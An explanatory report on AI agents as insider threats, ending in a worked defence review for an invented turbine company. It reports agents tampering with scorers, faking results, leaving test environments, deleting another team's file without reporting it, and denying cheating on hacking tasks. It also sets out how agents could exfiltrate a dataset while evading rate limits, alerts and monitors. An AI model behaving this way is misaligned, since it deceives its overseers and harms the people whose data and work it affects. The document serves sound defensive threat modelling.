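Reruns like Anthropic's are probably the best available way to look for hidden aims, but they require access to the model. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. It wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

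### How often models cheat

Incident reports can't show how common such behaviour is across models, because each developer looked for different things. In December 2026, Gray Swan published comparable figures for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

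The cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The choice of model can therefore matter more than many safeguards. Even a few cases may be a problem in a team of agents, because the agents in Vaid's experiments readily copied a cheat that a check had accepted.

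As with attack success rates, an average can hide a consistent weakness. A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, so a reviewer should check the results for the scenarios closest to the work the agent will do.

Low scores on ordinary tasks may also be a poor guide to behaviour in difficult security work. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of the best performer in Gray Swan's test, took unauthorised actions more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI may have improved its models since, or the two tests may measure different tendencies. In July, AISI had found that all five leading models it tested cheated on hacking tasks and that most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating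 cheated*).

A cheating rate also does not measure hidden aims. Jia Tan did useful work on XZ Utils for two years and would probably have had a cheating rate close to zero until the last few weeks.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic makes a serious case in its August risk report that its models are not yet dangerous insiders. It argues that they are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the faults it knows about would do little expected harm, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of what remains. It also lists ways this could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. Anthropic rated the overall risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) was slightly more reassuring, calling the risk from the previous summer's models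 "very low, but not fully negligible".

In October, METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged the company's evidence far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment. They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, and examples missing from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

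The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions before publication.

Their reason for agreeing matters when judging defences. If a model is safe mainly because it lacks the skill to do serious damage, its owner is relying on a protection that each new model may weaken, as the exploit measurements showed for browser security. In its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, which suggests that the margin may have been small.

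Anthropic deserves credit for how it handled its incidents. It looked for them without waiting for a complaint, published the transcript that worried it most, corrected its first account in a way that made its models look worse, and agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. It also reasonably argues that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to mount a cyberattack and more safeguards are running. It tested Fable 5's hacking filters and found that they would have blocked the three main incidents. However, its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

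### What nobody has measured

Current models already have many of the persistent insider's traits. They can work on one obstacle for many hours, hundreds of copies can try at once, and in OpenAI's case the defender paid for the attempts. A reviewer can treat this persistence as observed, and should expect safeguards that are merely tedious to bypass to fail against an agent with a difficult task.

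It remains an assumption that a model would carry an aim from one task to the next and hide it from its operator. In the agentic misalignment studies, models carried out secret sabotage, but only within single invented scenarios. It is still reasonable to plan for such an aim when an agent could do irreversible damage, because the available searches would probably miss it.

The largest of these searches covered roughly 481 million of Anthropic's transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as the four. Finding no cases in that many transcripts would suggest a rate below 1 in 100 million only if the method could recognise hidden aims. Anthropic first looked for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that showed them. An agent that quietly weakened the code it was writing would not have needed internet access, so the first step could have discarded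 its transcript before Claude reviewed it.

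## A worked review of one organisation's defences

A company that runs AI agents has to decide how to spend its security budget, even though nobody knows how likely an AI model is to carry a hidden aim from one task to the next. This section uses an invented company to show how to make that decision. Its costs, success rates and detection rates are also invented, so they aren't suitable for a real review.

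The company designs turbine blades. Its most valuable possession is a dataset of 10,000 files containing the results of 20 years of tests on metal alloys. The company would lose about $20 million if anyone else got hold of the files. It employs 200 people and runs 1,000 AI agents, all on the same model.

*Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 insider cases collected by CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University. It recommends starting with the organisation's critical assets and asking who has access to each, how often somebody checks that access, and how to revoke it. The reviewer finds that 30 employees and 50 agents need the dataset for their work, but 125 employees and all 1,000 agents can open it. The agents all have access because they share an account that somebody approved long ago.

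The review considers three attackers. The opportunist is any criminal who would sell the files or demand a ransom. The state-placed employee is an engineer who took the job to copy the whole dataset and can wait years to do it. The misaligned agent keeps trying to send the dataset outside the company, and other agents may do the same because they share its model. The reviewer assumes a 2% chance each year that a state tries to place someone, and a separate 2% chance each year that the agents start trying to send the dataset out.

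### What the eight defences achieve

In the table, the first figure in each pair is the chance that a defence, used alone, stops the attacker's whole campaign. The second is the chance that it doesn't stop the attacker but somebody notices in time to save the data. For opportunists, a campaign means everything criminals try against the company in a year. Staff hours are the working time employees lose to each defence.

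| Defence | Cost a year | Staff hours | Opportunist | State-placed employee | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Login codes by text message** | $20,000 | 400 | 80% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| **Limit of 100 files an hour for each user or agent** | $10,000 | 600 | 10% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| **Monthly access form, signed by any manager** | $50,000 | 3,000 | 30% / 5% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
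| **Three relay machines in front of the dataset** | $200,000 | 1,500 | 60% / 5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| **Vetting of new staff** | $40,000 | 100 | 0% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| **Alert if one user or agent copies over 500 files a day** | $30,000 | 100 | 0% / 50% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 5% |
| **Monthly review of access records** | $50,000 | 0 | 0% / 5% | 0% / 20% | 0% / 1% |
| **AI monitor that runs on the agents' own model** | $100,000 | 300 | 0% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% |
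| **Total** | $500,000 | 6,000 | | | |

The engineer copies 50 files a day, far too few to set off the alert, and has the whole dataset after 200 working days. About ten monthly reviews take place in that time. If each had an independent 3% chance of catching her, the combined chance would be 26%. But an investigator who overlooks something in March may well overlook it again in April, so the table uses 20%.

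The agents are much faster. Twenty of them can each copy 500 files in five hours, which gives them the whole dataset without breaking the hourly limit or setting off the alert. The monthly review will almost certainly come too late.

Multiplying the failure rates in each column is usually the wrong way to find out how well the eight defences work together. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) explains that two components that each fail once in 1,000 times fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent, and that claims of independence are "rarely (if ever) correct". For example, a criminal who takes over an employee's laptop may get past both the login code and the relay machines.

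The reviewer can still work out upper and lower limits on each adversary's chance of getting the dataset. Together, the defences catch at most the sum of their individual percentages, if each catches different attacks, and at least the highest single percentage, if they overlap completely. For the engineer, the percentages add up to 43% and the highest is 20%, so her chance of getting the dataset is between 57% and 80%. The agents' chance is between 84% and 90%. For opportunists, the reviewer can conclude only that the chance is no higher than 20%.

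The login codes, the hourly limit and the relay machines do nothing against either insider, and the access form does almost nothing. These four defences take up $280,000 of the $500,000 budget and 5,500 of the 6,000 staff hours. At $50 an hour, the 6,000 hours cost the company $300,000 that isn't in the security budget.

Tedious defences can also create risks. Anthropic observes that people bypass security when the approved way is slow. An engineer tired of the monthly form may keep a private copy of the dataset on his laptop, where most of the eight defences don't protect it.

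### Moving the money

The budget stays at $500,000. The next table shows how the reviewer would spend it, with the same kinds of figures.

| Defence | Cost a year | Staff hours | Opportunist | State-placed employee | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Login codes by text message (kept)** | $20,000 | 400 | 80% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| **Vetting of new staff (kept)** | $40,000 | 100 | 0% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
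| **Hourly limit, now shared by all agents** | $20,000 | 800 | 10% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| **Access only for the 30 employees and 50 agents who need it** | $90,000 | 500 | 60% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 40% / 0% |
| **Network connections only to approved addresses** | $80,000 | 700 | 50% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 60% / 0% |
| **Five-minute hold on outgoing files, with a check by another developer's model** | $100,000 | 200 | 0% / 30% | 0% / 5% | 0% / 50% |
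| **Daily totals across all accounts, a weekly review and someone on call** | $110,000 | 200 | 0% / 30% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 30% |
| **Campaign tests** | $40,000 | 300 | | | |
| **Total** | $500,000 | 3,200 | | | |

The company should keep the login codes because it will always face opportunistic criminals. Dropping the codes would save $20,000 and make no difference to either insider. But the strongest remaining defence stops only 60% of criminal campaigns, so the criminals' chance of success could be as high as 40% instead of 20%. Hardware keys would be better still. Two for each employee, at an assumed $50 each, would cost $20,000 once, so the company should switch to them when it can.

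The relay machines also stop many criminals, but they cost ten times as much as the codes, and removing unnecessary access gives similar protection. After the change, 170 of the 200 employees can't open the dataset, so a stolen login usually won't give access to it. The monthly form is no longer needed either, because the people who still have access use the dataset every week.

Removing access to the dataset from 950 of the 1,000 agents is a 95% improvement if a strange instruction or document has made one agent misbehave, because that agent probably won't have access. But if the fault is in the model, the 50 agents that can still open the dataset have it too. The 40% in the table is a guess that allows for both possibilities.

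Restricting network connections is the strongest defence against the agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), US government guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, recommends a strict list of permitted connections and a monitored gateway for any traffic that has to leave. Network restrictions do much less against the engineer, who can take files home on paper. In the cases Gardner and colleagues collected, email was the most common way of taking data out, with 141 incidents, but 90 involved removable media such as memory sticks, 80 paper and 42 word of mouth.

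Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer strongest against whatever is most likely to get through the others. The weekly review should therefore count the files the engineer opens and prints, as well as those she sends. If each review had an independent 3% chance of catching her, 40 reviews would have a 70% chance of catching her. The table uses 50%, again because the same investigator may keep missing the same thing.

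Spending on detection and response rises from $180,000 to $210,000, and the response should become much faster. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that detection and response took 15 hours on average in a survey of 600 heads of security by the vendor Trellix. If this company took that long, the 20 agents would have finished ten hours before the company responded under the old limit. Under the shared limit, they would have only 1,500 files after 15 hours, so the person on call could still save most of the dataset, and the five-minute hold may save the rest.

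That person has to be able to stop every agent at once. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to build such a mechanism before they need it and to practise using it. If one false alarm a month stops all the agents for half an hour, the company loses six hours of their work a year.

Watching employees more closely also has drawbacks. Gardner and colleagues point out that European data-protection law limits an insider-risk programme to the personal data it needs. The company should find it much easier to justify counting the test files an engineer opens than reading her messages.

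After these changes, the engineer has at most a 50% chance of getting the dataset, down from at least 57%. The agents have at most a 40% chance, down from at least 84%. On these figures, the new arrangement is better against both insiders, however much the defences overlap. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this kind of comparison is a good use of rough probabilities, because it can hold even when the individual estimates are poor. The upper limit for opportunists is still 20%, so we can't tell from the calculation whether the company is better or worse protected against them.

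A patient engineer has an even chance of taking the dataset, which is still uncomfortably high, but the change cost nothing extra. It also gives employees back 2,800 hours a year, worth $140,000.

### One changed assumption

The 2% chance that the agents start heading towards the dataset is the least certain figure in the review. The next table shows the insider loss each defence prevents per dollar spent, at a 2% chance and at 0.2%. For example, the network restrictions prevent 10% of the engineer's thefts and 60% of the agents'. With a 2% chance of each attack and $20 million at stake, they prevent an expected loss of $280,000 a year for $80,000, or $3.50 per dollar spent.

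| Defence | Saved per dollar if the agents' chance is 2% | Saved per dollar if it is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricted network connections** | $3.50 | $0.80 |
| **Totals, weekly review and someone on call** | $2.91 | $1.93 |
| **Access only for those who need it** | $2.67 | $1.07 |
| **Five-minute hold with a separate model** | $2.20 | $0.40 |
| **Vetting** | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Vetting moves from last place to first, and the network restrictions fall from first to fourth. The hold no longer pays for itself, at least against insiders. The weekly review stays second and restricted access stays third, so the company can buy both even though nobody can yet settle the argument about AI. The old AI monitor saved only 40 cents per dollar spent even at 2%, and the relay machines saved nothing.

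These figures leave out opportunists, though the network restrictions also help against them. Each figure is for one defence used alone, so the savings can't be added together. Two defences may stop the same theft, and adding their savings would count the same $20 million loss twice.

### Testing a whole campaign

The company now needs to test whether its guesses are roughly right. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a guide to testing banks and other financial firms, is a good model because its tests are meant to imitate a persistent attacker. Testers work on the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the test, and it does not tell the staff who defend the systems.

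Real attackers may have months to prepare, so the firm can give its testers inside information. If the testers get stuck, the firm can also give them a "leg-up", such as a login. A test of insider defences should begin with a leg-up. The firm would give the tester an engineer's job, login and knowledge of the alarms, then let her change her methods whenever one fails.

Even 12 weeks is too short to reproduce the engineer's theft, because at 50 files a day she would have copied only 3,000 of the 10,000 files. The company can test the rest by adding invented thefts to ten months of old access records and giving the records to the investigators who do the weekly review. If the investigators find eight of 20 thefts, each with a different pattern of copying, the company can replace the 50% in the table with something closer to 40%.

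To test its defences against the agents, the company can build a copy of its systems with a fake dataset, then tell the same model to get the data out. The model should have its usual permissions, run in the usual number of copies, and get many attempts. A model told to steal may not behave like a misaligned one, but the test still shows whether the defences hold against an agent that keeps trying.

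NIST, NSA and CISA recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them, but using AI only where an agent that strays beyond the test can't harm critical systems. This condition matters because the summer's incidents all began as security tests. The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to often find and exploit configuration mistakes.

The score should cover the whole campaign. Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts and the defences stop 297. They stopped 99% of attempts, but they still failed if one of the other three got the whole dataset out. The company should record how many files got out, how long it took anyone to notice, whether the response stopped every agent, and whether the tester could start again.

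The ECB framework has no pass or fail, which is sensible because a few campaigns can't prove that a system is safe. If three independent campaigns all fail, the true chance that a campaign succeeds could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. The test is much better at finding routes that nobody had thought of, and the testers and defenders can then review together what the testers did.

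The ECB expects firms to repeat the full test only about every three years because it is expensive. The $40,000 a year in the invented budget would pay for one $120,000 test in that time. But the company may change its AI model several times between tests, so it should repeat the part of the test that involves the agents after each change.

In November 2025 Anthropic moved an agent that helps with security incidents from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. During an incident, the agent found the cause of a fault before any human arrived, then asked another agent to write a repair, which it had never done before. A person reviewed the repair before it went into use, and the agent's narrow permissions limited what could go wrong. A review that had relied on the agent's lack of initiative would have been out of date from that day.

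### Signs of a bad review

A review that gives the success rate of a single attempt but not the number of attempts the attacker gets leaves out the effect of persistence. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes its tests on a Claude model from 2024. Across five tasks that an attacker might try to make an agent carry out, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts at each task.

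In the same tests, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks developed for the model being tested succeeded 81% of the time. That model is old and the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but a reviewer who tries only well-known attacks can still underestimate how vulnerable a system is. In a later public competition, described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack on each of 13 leading models.

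An average can also hide the attack that matters most. In CAISI's tests, stealing and deleting a user's largest files had a low success rate, but it would have done far more harm than sending a harmless email. A review of the turbine company should give a separate result for theft of the dataset.

A review can be badly wrong if it multiplies the layers' probabilities as if the layers were independent. For the original eight defences, multiplying would have put the opportunists' chance of success at just under 2%, though the same figures allow up to 20%. *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures* cites a similar calculation for a system with three components. Each could fail 1.8% of the time if they failed independently, but had to fail less than 0.5% of the time once the calculation included shared causes of failure.

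Another bad sign is an attacker profile copied from elsewhere. In the cases that Gardner and colleagues collected, the most common sources of stress were dismissal (375 incidents) and resignation (245). A company that copied this profile would watch people who are leaving. That helps against ordinary data theft, but the state-placed engineer has good reason to stay. The ECB requires a profile of the attackers who might target the specific firm, including their likely motives and methods.

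Official guidance can leave the same kind of gap. CISA updated its guide to insider threats in 2026 for the first time in six years. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI covers its use to deceive employees but not AI agents as insiders. A reviewer relying on that guide alone could follow every recommendation and never ask about the 1,000 agents.

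### Whether anyone can afford this

A company cannot afford to protect most of what it owns against the worst attacker. Gardner and colleagues say that there will "never be enough funds to prevent all incidents". But the turbine company planned for persistent insiders only where its most valuable dataset was at stake, and did so within its existing budget. Its invoices and website can rely on ordinary defences.

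The review should also name the attackers it left out: a great power running a top-priority operation, and an engineer and an investigator who work together. The company can also use the savings per dollar to decide where to stop spending. If it comes to put the agents' chance at 0.2%, it shouldn't buy the five-minute hold just because it can imagine a worse attacker.

A small firm may not have $500,000, but it can remove access that nobody uses, which mostly takes an administrator's time. Regulators accept that testing should depend on size and risk. *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator (the FMA) on the EU's digital resilience rules, explains that only selected institutions have to run full tests that imitate real attackers.

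The objection is strongest when many people need the data. If 150 of the 200 employees used the whole dataset every day, restricting access would stop the company from doing its work. If each engineer needed only a fifth of the files, though, the company could split the dataset, and an insider could take only 2,000 files unless she got into another part. If even that is impractical, Anthropic advises that someone with the authority to accept the risk should do so deliberately. At the turbine company, a director would sign a statement that a patient engineer could probably take all 10,000 files.
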